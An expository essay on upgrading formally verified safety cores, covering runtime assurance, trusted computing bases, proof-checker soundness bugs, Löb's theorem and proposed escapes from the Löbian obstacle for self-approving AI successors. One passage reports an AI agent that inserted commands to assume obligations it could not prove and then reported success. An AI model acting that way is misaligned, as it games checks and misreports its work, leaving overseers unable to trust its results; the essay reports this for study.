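# Upgrading a verified safety core and the regress of trusted updates

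## What a verified safety core is and why changing it starts a regress

A verified safety core is a small program that sits between a larger, unproven program and the machinery it controls. The core checks each action before it takes effect and can block or replace it. Because engineers have proved mathematically that the core enforces a stated rule, the rule should hold however badly the larger program behaves. Control engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. It is often proposed for machines that run on AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, places such a layer beneath all its other safeguards.

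The core sometimes has to change. Whatever approves the new version must also be trustworthy, and it may eventually need replacing too, which creates the regress of trusted updates.

### An unproven controller and a small check

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce the three parts of such a system: a primary controller (here the pilot), a monitor that watches for imminent danger, and a simple backup controller that takes over. The safety argument concerns only the monitor and the backup, so engineers don't have to repeat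 it when the primary controller changes.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives an example using sorting. Suppose someone has verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and a check confirms that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The answer is therefore always correct, whoever wrote the fast program. Sha adds that a faster verified program could later replace the slow one. That replacement changes the core, and the guarantee that made the unverified program safe to use does not cover it.

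Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when the unproven part can change freely. Their gate produces a set of permitted actions at each step, and the unproven part can control the motors only through those actions. Over n steps, the chance of breaking the safety rule is then at most α₁ + … + αₙ + η, where αᵢ bounds the chance that the permitted set at step i contains any unsafe action, and η is the risk left over in the original safety case. This bound still holds if the planner is replaced mid-run, even by an adversary.

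A weaker gate, which judges proposals one at a time and wrongly passes 5% of unsafe ones, fails this test. A planner that submits ten independent unsafe proposals has a 0.40 probability of getting at least one through, and with fifty the probability rises to 0.92. Both the theorem and the counterexample assume a fixed gate, so replacing the gate means justifying every term in the bound again.

### A warehouse robot

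A warehouse robot might have a safety core that enforces one rule: the robot may move at no more than 2 m/s within 3 m of a person. An AI system writes the robot's planner, which chooses routes and speeds, and rewrites it as the warehouse changes. Nobody verifies the planner. The core treats each command as what *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) calls an untrusted suggestion, and brakes unless the command is known to be safe.

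The core must keep the machine in states from which it can go on satisfying the rule. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish these from the larger set of states that satisfy the rule now. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. For the robot, slowing from speed v to 2 m/s takes (v² − 4)/(2b) metres, where b is the deceleration its brakes can deliver. If v is 4 m/s and b is 2 m/s², that distance is 3 m. The core must therefore start braking 6 m from a person who is standing still, and earlier if the person is walking towards the robot or the sensors lag. The proof depends on the strength of the brakes, even though the rule does not mention it.

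*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a real robot of roughly this kind, a small wheeled inspection robot meant for nuclear sites, with a verified function that stops it when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. In laboratory tests, it stopped every time people moved obstacles into its path, but the proofs guarantee less than that. The requirement was to stop immediately, but the verification tool could not express timing, so the team proved that the robot's safety program eventually believes it has stopped. They also proved the override logic on a model of the Python code rather than on the code itself, and the safety function shared its laser scanner and computer with the unverified navigation software.

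### Terms

All those shared and unproved parts belong to the trusted computing base. NIST, the US standards agency, defines this in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the hardware, firmware and software protections that enforce a security policy. For the robot, it means everything that must work for the speed limit to hold: the core, the processor, the sensors, the brakes, and usually the compiler that turned the core's source code into machine code.

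A specification states formally what the core must do. A formal proof is an argument in which every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules, and a proof checker is a program that checks each step. Many proofs about software establish refinement, meaning that the lower-level system can behave only in ways the higher-level description allows. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes such a proof for the operating-system kernel seL4, linking its code to an abstract specification.

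Updates also need two tools from cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature on a new core shows the robot who released it, but only the proof can show whether the core obeys the speed limit.

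### Why a core cannot simply stay as it is

Hardware changes are the plainest reason to update a core. Suppose the warehouse starts loading the robot more heavily and its braking falls from 2 to 1 m/s². The old core still begins to brake at 6 m, so the robot now crosses the 3 m line at about 3.2 m/s, even though the code and proof are unchanged. A core can check for this kind of change. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes monitors that compare successive measurements with what the model permits and trigger a fail-safe stop when they disagree. This limits the harm, but weaker brakes also weaken the emergency stop, and the robot is of little use until someone corrects the core.

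Specifications also turn out to be wrong. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify a collection of security software. The proof tool verified all 49,280 proof obligations, but defects remained. In one module, the agent swapped two fields in the derivation of an encryption key. The proofs still passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The opening handshake also worked, but the first encrypted packet failed against an independent program.

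Cryptography can break too. Someone who learns to forge signatures in the robot's scheme can send it a core with no speed limit, and the instruction to adopt a new scheme must be signed with the old one. Owners also want new features. Even seL4, designed to be general enough to avoid re-verification, has gained real-time scheduling and support for virtual machines since its first proof.

### Five things an upgrade may replace

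An upgrade can replace the core's code, its proof, its specification, the proof checker, or the keys and people that authorize changes. Each replacement requires something else to remain unchanged.

New code is the easiest change to handle. If the robot's maker rewrites the core for a faster processor but keeps the same specification, checker and signing key, anyone can write the code, provided it comes with a proof that it refines the old specification. The description of the machine the code runs on must also stay accurate, and a new processor puts that in doubt. Philipp's proofs concern source code, so a fault in the unverified compiler could make the compiled code violate the proved properties. Klein and colleagues extend their proofs to the binary, which removes the compiler from the trusted base, but they still rely on a model of the hardware and do not model the boot process.

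Sometimes only the proof changes, perhaps because the old one no longer runs on the current version of the tools. We don't need to trust the author of a proof. Proof assistants contain a lot of machinery for finding proofs, and *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that a small central checker, called the kernel, rejects any invalid proofs this machinery produces. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), which describes AI-written proofs about software and hardware, no human reviews any proof.

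The list of permitted assumptions must stay fixed, along with the specification and the checker. When an agent in Philipp's project could not prove some obligations, it inserted commands telling the tool to assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer caught it. *AI with Authority* addresses the same danger by auditing the axioms behind every theorem.

Changing the specification is harder, because the proof no longer has a fixed target. If someone edits the robot's rule from 3 m to 0.3 m, the maker can write new code, prove that it meets the new rule and sign it, and no tool will flag the mistake. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) identifies this as the mistake a proof checker cannot catch, and calls for more careful review and testing of specifications now that AI writes proofs. The purpose of the rule, which is set out in a safety standard or known only to the people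 involved, has to stay fixed. A proof can help when the new rule is stricter, since the maker can show that the new rule implies the old one, but it cannot show that a looser rule is still safe enough.

The proof checker needs replacing more often than its reputation suggests. The dangerous fault is a soundness bug, which *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes as a flaw that allows an accepted proof of the proposition False, from which any statement follows. Lean (2026), a widely used proof assistant, fixed one in its kernel on 22 July 2026, after a researcher found it with the help of an AI model. Another Lean (2026) release fixed a second bug six days later. A proof accepted by the flawed version cannot show that the repair is correct, since that version could accept a proof of anything. A different checker, or people reading the code, must verify the repair. An independent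 checker called nanoda did not share the second bug, but the bug's discoverer built a proof that exploited it together with an unrelated flaw in nanoda. A second checker therefore helps, but it does not guarantee protection against a determined forger.

The regress finally reaches keys and people. The robot might accept a new signing key because the old key signed it. A thief who has the old key can also sign a new one, so some safeguard must remain out of the thief's reach: a second key in another building, a group whose members must agree, or a key fixed in the hardware, as in secure boot.

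### Where the regress begins

A regress starts when the specification, the checker or the authorizing keys must change, because something outside the part being replaced must then approve the change, and that approver must itself be shown to be trustworthy. Replacing only the code or proof does not start one. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits how far the current core can avoid the regress by using a proof to approve its own successor.

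The difficulty arose early in work on the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance, which was first developed to let engineers safely upgrade feedback control and radar systems while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) lists as its first requirement that an architecture built to support change must itself be changeable. It also describes an "upgrade paradox". If three identical computers vote on each action, upgrading one has no effect because the other two outvote it, while upgrading two lets them outvote the third even when the new version has a bug.

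Their answer was to have the computers judge whichever one is in control against a shared model of acceptable behaviour, instead of comparing outputs. A new component runs on live data with its output disconnected until it stabilises. This works well for controllers, but it is weaker evidence for a safety core, because the core matters most in rare emergencies that a trial run may never include. Safety also now depends on the shared model being correct.

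*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a recent case in which the regress moved several steps. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel after an automatic safety check. That check rejects many safe programs, so researchers added a way for users to supply proofs from outside the kernel. Safety then also depended on the code that checks those proofs, about 5,000 lines of C. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that code and showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted. They wrote a verified replacement that takes the same proofs and runs faster. Its correctness still depends on the C compiler, the program that prints the verified code as C, the part of Linux that generates the statements to be proved, several formal models, and the kernel of Lean, the system they used for their proofs.

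Machine checking can be worthwhile even though some software must still be trusted. Keel removed 13 known faults and ruled out whole classes of others, and many other people use and examine the software it still relies on, such as a compiler. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, argues that machine checking merely moves trust into software that automated tools can already attack. The July bugs lend this some support, but the argument goes too far given those gains. It is harder to tell whether anyone can replace the remaining trusted software without losing the guarantee.

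| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theorems about self-trust | Can a system approve an equally strong successor by proof alone? |
| Proof checkers that have replaced themselves | How little must people still take on faith when the checker changes? |
| Threat analyses of update protocols | Which stolen keys can a design survive? |
| Records of deployed systems | What do changes to verified code and root keys cost, and what goes wrong? |
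| Experiments with AI-written proofs | Can machines restore a proof cheaply after the code changes? |
| Reports of attacks | How do bad updates get through with genuine signatures? |

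## Löb's theorem and the approval of an equal successor

The regress would stop if a core could approve its own replacement by proof, without outside involvement. This is harder when the successor will accept new commands or versions whenever they come with a proof of safety. Before approving such a successor, the present core needs some assurance that whatever the successor proves will be true. If both reason from the same axioms, the core needs assurance that whatever those axioms prove is true, and two theorems of mathematical logic show that it cannot prove this.

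### What a theory can prove about itself

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. A standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for induction. The notation T ⊢ A means that the theory T proves the sentence A.

Sentences and proofs are strings of symbols, so logicians can give each one a number. "Some number encodes a proof of A in T" is then a sentence about numbers, which T can express and use in proofs. The notation □A abbreviates this sentence. T ⊢ A says from outside T that T proves A, while □A is a sentence in T's own language. The symbol ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, and ¬ means "not". T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, so ¬□⊥ expresses T's consistency within T.

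Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency statement, ¬□⊥. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that this applies only to proofs within the theory. Mathematicians can still prove the theory consistent by other means. Gerhard Gentzen did so for Peano arithmetic (PA) in 1936, using a form of induction that PA cannot justify.

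A safety core needs soundness, meaning that whatever T proves is true. Consistency is not enough, because adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a consistent theory that proves a falsehood. Soundness cannot be expressed as a single sentence of T, because T's language cannot define "is true" for its own sentences. It can only be expressed as a schema, □A → A ("if T proves A, then A"), with a separate instance for each sentence A. Consistency is the instance where A is ⊥.

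In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Löb's theorem states that T ⊢ □A → A if and only if T ⊢ A. T therefore proves a case of its soundness schema only when it already proves A, so the case adds nothing. If T has no proof that a certain command is safe, T cannot prove that the command would be safe if such a proof existed.

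### The proof, line by line

Löb's proof imitates a paradox that the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* illustrates with Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose S is true. Then what S states holds, and since S is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what S states, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids this paradox because it cannot express "is true", but it can express "is provable", which Löb's proof uses instead.

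The proof relies on four facts about T:

- **P1.** If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. When a proof exists, T can confirm each of its steps.
- **P2.** T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
- **P3.** T ⊢ □A → □□A. T can carry out the reasoning behind P1 for itself. Showing this for PA takes about a dozen pages.
- **Diagonal lemma.** For any property that T can express, there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent (↔) to "S has this property".

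One direction of the theorem is easy, since if T proves A it also proves "if anything, then A". For the other direction, assume that T ⊢ □A → A for some sentence A. T then proves each of these lines in turn:

| Line | What T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → A) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | S → (□S → A) | Half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → A)) | Line 2 and P1 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → A) | Line 3 and P2 |
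| 5 | □S → (□□S → □A) | Line 4 and P2 |
| 6 | □S → □□S | P3 |
| 7 | □S → □A | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □A → A | The assumption |
| 9 | □S → A | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | Lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □S | Line 10 and P1 |
| 12 | A | Lines 9 and 11 |

Line 1 gives a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then A". By line 7, T has proved without any special assumption that if S is provable, so is A. The assumption is used only at line 8, to get from "A is provable" to "A". Line 9 is equivalent to S by line 1, so T proves S, and the rest follows as in the Santa Claus argument.

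Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where A is ⊥. A theory that proves its own consistency proves □⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. A theory that proves its entire soundness schema likewise proves every sentence, so a robot core built on it could find a valid proof that driving at full speed into a crowd is safe.

### An agent that wants to build its equal

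Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this into a problem about successors in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their agent has a goal and takes an action a only after proving Safe(a) in T, where Safe(a) is the statement that a will either achieve the goal or change nothing that matters. For the warehouse robot, Safe(a) would mean that carrying out command a keeps the robot within its speed limit. The agent can also build another agent, ideally a more capable one that follows the same rule and reasons in the same theory.

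The parent should not have to work out beforehand what its successor will do. If it could predict every move, the successor would hardly be more capable than the parent. It therefore reasons about all the successor's actions at once. By examining the design, and confirming for example that the motors run only after a valid proof arrives, the parent can prove:

*For every action a, if the successor does a, then □Safe(a).*

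To approve the successor, it must prove:

*For every action a, if the successor does a, then Safe(a).*

The two statements differ by one box. To remove it, the parent needs □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action a that the successor might take. This is the soundness schema for T, applied to statements about safety. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance of this schema only if it already proves that the action is safe.

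The parent cannot instead prove that the successor will never find a proof of safety for any other action. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that T does *not* prove some sentence would also be a proof that T is consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof.

The parent would carry out action a itself if it found a proof of Safe(a), but it cannot approve a successor on the grounds that the successor follows the same policy, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

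The same problem arises in other designs. In *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, each agent in a long sequence chooses whether to continue, quit or explode. Each reasons in PA and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Sensible agents would continue indefinitely, but for some lists of payoffs these agents fail to trust their successors. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found that naive designs in another logical model either cannot justify safe changes to themselves or reason incorrectly and allow an agent to put off an important task for ever, with each version leaving it to the next.

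### A finite supply of weaker theories

T cannot prove its own soundness, but a stronger theory can. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, in a form that covers every action at once. If T is sound, the added axioms are true, so T+1 is sound too. An agent that reasons in T+1 can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T, because the step from a statement's provability in T to the statement itself is now an axiom. It cannot approve a successor that reasons in T+1, since Löb's theorem applies to T+1 as well. Adding the soundness schema for T+1 gives T+2, and the same construction can be repeated. An agent that reasons in any of these theories can approve successors that reason in earlier ones, but not successors that reason in the same theory.

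Suppose the warehouse robot's core starts at T+3, and each version accepts whatever it can prove safe. Version 1 approves version 2, which reasons in T+2. Version 2 approves version 3 at T+1, and version 3 approves version 4 at T. Version 4 can still check the planner's commands, but it has no soundness axioms left for approving a version 5. (It may be able to prove some theory weaker than T sound, which would lengthen the chain a little.) With an upgrade every six months, the core reaches version 4 after a year and a half. Engineers could then install a fresh core at T+3, but that approval would come from outside the system, and the regress would resume.

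Every chain of successors is finite, however high in the tower it begins. The theory T+ω combines T, T+1, T+2 and so on, where ω is the first infinite ordinal, the position that comes after every whole number. An agent at T+ω can approve a successor at T+n for any whole number n, but it must choose one, and after that at most n steps down the tower remain. An agent at T+ω+1 can approve a successor at T+ω, which then faces the same choice. The ordinals continue far beyond this, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

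Each step down also loses some reasoning power, though a robot that calculates braking distances would not need it. For example, Goodstein's theorem says that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero, even though they can grow enormously first. PA can prove this for each particular starting number but not for all of them together. PA+1 can prove the general theorem because it can combine "PA proves every case" with "whatever PA proves is true".

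Its maker might also reply that a finite chain can be long enough. A core that starts at T+1,000,000 and changes once a day would last for more than 2,700 years. Starting higher also requires little extra trust. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* makes this point about a similar tower of theories built on set theory, where anyone who sees that the bottom theory is sound can see that the ones above it are sound as well.

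This reply seems good enough for a warehouse, but it does not solve the tiling problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed, in which an agent must be able to approve an endless series of successors built like itself. In the tower, every approval forces an agent to give up axioms it has found no fault with.

### Which upgrades meet the obstacle

Most upgrades to a real safety core don't need the soundness schema. Suppose the maker sends new braking code with a proof in T that the code meets the specification, and the core's checker verifies the proof. T has then proved the statement "this code meets the specification" itself, so the core doesn't have to infer the statement from the fact that T proves it. As long as each upgrade comes with its own proof of this kind, the core can keep approving upgrades forever without moving to a weaker theory.

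T cannot prove in advance that every upgrade the core will ever accept in this way will meet the specification, because that would require T to prove that its own proofs about code are always right. Engineers who accept T as sound can prove this statement in T+1, and they need to do it only once.

This distinction matters for a recent proposal about programs that inspect and rewrite themselves. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that requiring a proof for every modification makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system. Löb's theorem allows this, provided the proof about the whole system either takes modifications one at a time or uses a stronger theory than the modifications' own proofs do.

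New code therefore passes if it comes with a concrete proof, but it can still meet the obstacle if it acts on proofs of its own. Suppose the maker replaces the fixed braking rule with code that lets through any command the planner can prove safe in T. A proof that this version keeps to the speed limit must show that commands with such proofs really are safe, and T cannot show that. The maker can easily avoid the problem by having the planner write its proofs in a weaker theory. Braking distances need only the algebra of real numbers, and Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that the standard theory of that algebra is complete and that a mechanical procedure can decide every question in it. Gödel's theorems do not apply to this theory, and a reasonably strong T can prove it sound.

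Replacing a proof with another proof of the same statement raises no difficulty if the new one uses the same axioms. A proof that needs an extra axiom changes the theory, so engineers should treat it as a change to the checker.

When the **specification** changes, Löb's theorem does not affect the concrete proof that a stricter rule implies the old one, or the judgement that a looser rule is still safe enough. It does matter if the new specification replaces the rule that every command must be safe with the rule that every command must be *provably safe in T*. T cannot prove that a core obeying the new rule also obeys the old one, even though the two seem interchangeable and the new one sounds stricter.

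The obstacle matters most for the proof checker. If the maker wants a faster checker for the same logic, T can probably prove that the new program accepts only valid T-proofs. That is an ordinary claim about a program and does not assert that T's theorems are true. Engineers have verified checkers this way, sometimes using the checker itself. But if the new checker uses a stronger logic, the old one cannot establish that the additions are sound, and people must accept them on other grounds.

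Löb's theorem does not apply to signing keys, because a signature is not a proof. Using an old key to sign a new one does resemble the agent's predicament, since it gives a kind of blanket approval to everything the new key will sign. But the danger is theft or bad judgement, and no choice of axioms would help with either.

### From idealized agents to engineering

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered their model as a way to study how an agent that insists on proof could ever justify trusting an agent just like itself. They did not predict that this obstacle would block AI, and programmers already ship software that updates itself without proving anything. Researchers have since proposed several remedies. *Löb's theorem*, an article on the forum LessWrong, mentions work on Payor's lemma, a similar result that might still hold when probabilities replace certainties, a case in which Löb's theorem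 breaks down.

The missing proof would not have been evidence for T's soundness anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent. An engineer who doubts the core's logic therefore loses nothing by lacking the proof. The agent in the model, however, already relies on T for everything it does and needs T's soundness as a premise for further reasoning. Engineers can supply that premise because they have reasons from outside T to accept it, such as long use or a proof in a stronger theory. A machine that must approve its successors without help from people cannot establish the premise within T.

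The model also leaves out most of the ways upgrades go wrong. Its agents read their successors' designs without error, run on hardware that never fails, and reason from a true description of the world. A warehouse robot with sound logic can still hit someone because its brakes have worn. The Lean bugs of July 2026 were in a program that checks proofs, and a proof that Lean's underlying logic is sound would not have revealed them. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a real core would need blanket approval for a successor, or what it would cost to have people approve each version instead.

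## Proposed escapes from the Löbian obstacle

Löb's proof relies on a few assumptions about the theory an agent reasons in, and researchers have tried giving up most of them. They all want an agent to be able to approve a successor from its design without predicting its actions, just as a chess player can expect a stronger program to win without knowing its moves. In a 2015 paper, Fallenstein and Soares called this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

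Soares and Fallenstein also designed Botworld (2014), a toy model of the problem in which robots on a simulated grid run programs, read one another's programs and build new robots. A robot that wants to hand its task to a better one must judge the candidate by its source code. Botworld poses this problem without solving it, and includes difficulties that pure logic leaves out, since the judging program has limited computing power and other robots can take apart the machine it runs on.

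### Chains with no last theory

The tower of theories T+3, T+2, T+1 runs out because whole numbers cannot descend for ever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper offers two ways round this. The first numbers the theories upwards in order of succession, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each Tₙ contains PA and a conditional form of the soundness schema:

*If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.*

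Checking whether a particular n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard theory of sets, takes a finite computation. Tₙ can therefore prove that n encodes no such proof and obtain the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent reasoning in T₀ can then approve a successor that reasons in T₁, which can approve one that reasons in T₂, without end. No theory in the chain proves its own soundness, so the chain does not conflict with Löb's theorem. Every theory in it is at least as strong as PA, and all of them are consistent if ZFC is.

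The drawback is that every theory in the chain proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If one of them could be consistently extended with the axiom that ZFC is consistent, the extended theory would prove that the chain never ends, with each theory verifying the next. An argument from Gödel's second theorem derives a contradiction from that. So the theories can verify their successors only because their axioms imply that the chain stops at some vast number that encodes a contradiction in ZFC. Hardly any mathematician thinks such a number exists. A robot's braking calculations would not depend on whether it does, but its maker would be installing a core whose axioms are probably false. Fallenstein found an endless sequence of true theories in the same year, but each proves only that the next is consistent, which is less than a core needs.

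The second construction, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same theory. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and this schema:

κ > 0 → (□A(κ) → A(κ − 1))

Here □ means provability in the enlarged theory itself, so a proof of a statement about κ supports the same statement about κ − 1. The schema is true whatever number κ stands for, because it holds vacuously at κ = 0 and each later case follows from the one before.

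Suppose the warehouse robot's core accepts an update only after proving that the robot will then keep to its speed limit for κ steps, and the successor follows the same rule. The parent can infer that the successor's choices will keep the limit for at least κ − 1 steps. It checks the handover step directly, which brings the total to the κ steps its rule requires. Parent and successor have the same axioms and rules, so the process can repeat forever. Löb's proof fails at line 8, which needs □A → A for the same sentence A. If A contains κ, the theory's schema for inferring truth from provability gives A with κ − 1 in place of κ, and if A does not contain κ, the schema still requires κ > 0, which the theory cannot prove.

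The agent can prove that the robot will keep the limit for κ steps, but not that it will *always* keep it. People who accept the theory can substitute every value of κ and draw the general conclusion themselves. The goal must also divide into steps, so the approach suits a speed limit better than an instruction to deliver a parcel eventually. Programmers have since built a related idea, model polymorphism, into the proof assistant HOL.

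### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes both constructions as clever but nonstandard in flavour, and starts from a simpler problem. A machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the machine's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved A, the condition for some action. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the machine can't act on the report alone and has to get the proof and check every line, even though it knows what the outcome will be.

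One patch is a rule that a proof of "A is provable" permits whatever a proof of A permits, but this fails if the machine proves "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. To fix this, Weaver introduces a new predicate, written here as Assert(A), which means that A has a perfect rational justification. Its axioms include A → Assert(A) but not the reverse, Assert(A) → A, and they don't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. Without these restrictions, a sentence that denies its own assertibility would produce a contradiction.

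Another axiom states that the theory's main axioms are assertible. The theory can then prove, as a single statement, that everything it proves is assertible. The argument is by induction on the lines of a proof, since the axioms are assertible and each inference leads from assertible lines to another assertible line. Weaver also adds a rule for action, the "box rule", under which Assert(A) permits any action that A permits. In the awkward case above, both halves now lead to Assert(A), so the machine may act. It never infers A from □A, so Löb's theorem does not stop it.

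Weaver proves a second theorem to answer the objection that the rule makes the machine act on statements it has not shown to be true. If the original theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves Assert(A) for a false sentence A of arithmetic, however many times "Assert" is repeated in front of it. It is not enough for the original theory to be consistent. If that theory is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the enlarged theory proves Assert(0 = 1). From this it can derive Assert(A) for every A, and the box rule would then permit every action. People still need grounds for believing that the original theory is sound.

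An independent successor is harder to handle because each handover adds a layer. If the successor acts on Assert(goal), the parent can derive only Assert(Assert(goal)). The parent must therefore accept one more layer than its successor does, and the layers eventually run out. Weaver gives the agents κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on layers, with an axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. No whole numbers satisfy all these axioms, since they would have to decrease forever. But any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, so no contradiction ever appears. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem has a standard solution in its present form.

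Weaver also mentions a simpler option, letting the second agent think but not act. In the warehouse robot, an update could then replace the code that searches for proofs, but not the code that releases commands to the motors. This seems the most usable suggestion in the paper, and it works because the upgrade cannot change the part that acts.

### Weaker logics

Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply only to theories with enough arithmetic. In the 1990s, the logician Dan Willard began constructing theories with slightly less than enough, some of which prove their own consistency. They take subtraction and division as basic operations in place of addition and multiplication. Such a theory can confirm that 12 × 12 = 144 by dividing 144 by 12, but it cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Gödel's argument encodes proofs as numbers and combines short proofs into longer ones. Without multiplication,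 the theory cannot prove that numbers large enough to encode the longer proofs exist, so the argument fails.

Willard's theories generally prove their own consistency only for a restricted style of proof that cannot reuse intermediate results, which can make proofs enormously longer. A safety core also needs soundness, which a proof of consistency does not establish.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) weakens a different assumption. Standard logics of belief assume that an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A, which is a counterpart of P3, and that an agent's beliefs never contradict each other. These two assumptions conflict for an agent that can consider self-referential sentences. The agent believes that it does not believe any contradiction, so it also believes "if I believe this contradiction, it is true", because it believes the first half is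 false. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

Ahrenbach replaces the counterpart of P3 with a weaker condition, under which an agent that believes A must consider it possible that it knows A. The agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. Ahrenbach defends this as a realistic modesty for people and agents like them.

The other half of the system, which deals with knowledge, becomes inconsistent once self-reference is allowed, because Ahrenbach keeps both the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that an agent knows every theorem. Take a sentence L equivalent to "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, L would be true, and then the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know L. This proves L, so by the rule the agent does know L, which is a contradiction. The philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published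 this "knower paradox" in 1960, and the argument does not use P3. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow self-referential sentences, so the knowledge half has to change. The belief half has no axiom that beliefs are true, so this argument does not affect it.

Even the belief half is of little use to a core that checks formal proofs. A designer can drop P3 as an assumption about an agent's beliefs, but not for provability in PA, where it is a fact about arithmetic.

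Restricting the agent to short proofs does not help either, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of bounded length. Ahrenbach describes this 2016 result by Andrew Critch. Critch used it to show that programs that read each other's source code can use bounded proofs to establish that they will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to cheat.

### Trust as a matter of probability

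Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning (recounted in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). An agent that reasons probabilistically might then expect its successor to be reliable without having to prove it.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out one version of this in the same year. Let ℙ be a function that assigns a probability to every sentence, in a language with a symbol P that refers to ℙ itself. Their reflection principle states that, for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

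if a < ℙ(A) < b, then ℙ(a < P(A) < b) = 1.

If ℙ gives A a probability strictly between a and b, then ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does so. Christiano and co-authors proved that a coherent ℙ with this property exists. Such a ℙ can therefore describe its own probabilities to any desired accuracy, though never exactly.

The principle avoids the paradoxes because it is inexact, but this inexactness also allows ℙ to be certain of a false sentence. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If ℙ(G) were below 1, the principle would make ℙ certain of "P(G) < 1", and therefore of G, which is a contradiction. Hence ℙ(G) = 1. But G is true only if its probability is below 1, so G is false even though ℙ is certain of it. The error is smaller than any measurable amount and would hardly matter to an agent weighing bets. But a core that treats probability 1 as permission to act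 would need some other protection against sentences like G.

Two other objections are more fundamental. No program can compute ℙ, because such a program could be used to separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which no program can do. Fallenstein also showed in 2014 that a natural design for an agent based on this principle can procrastinate forever.

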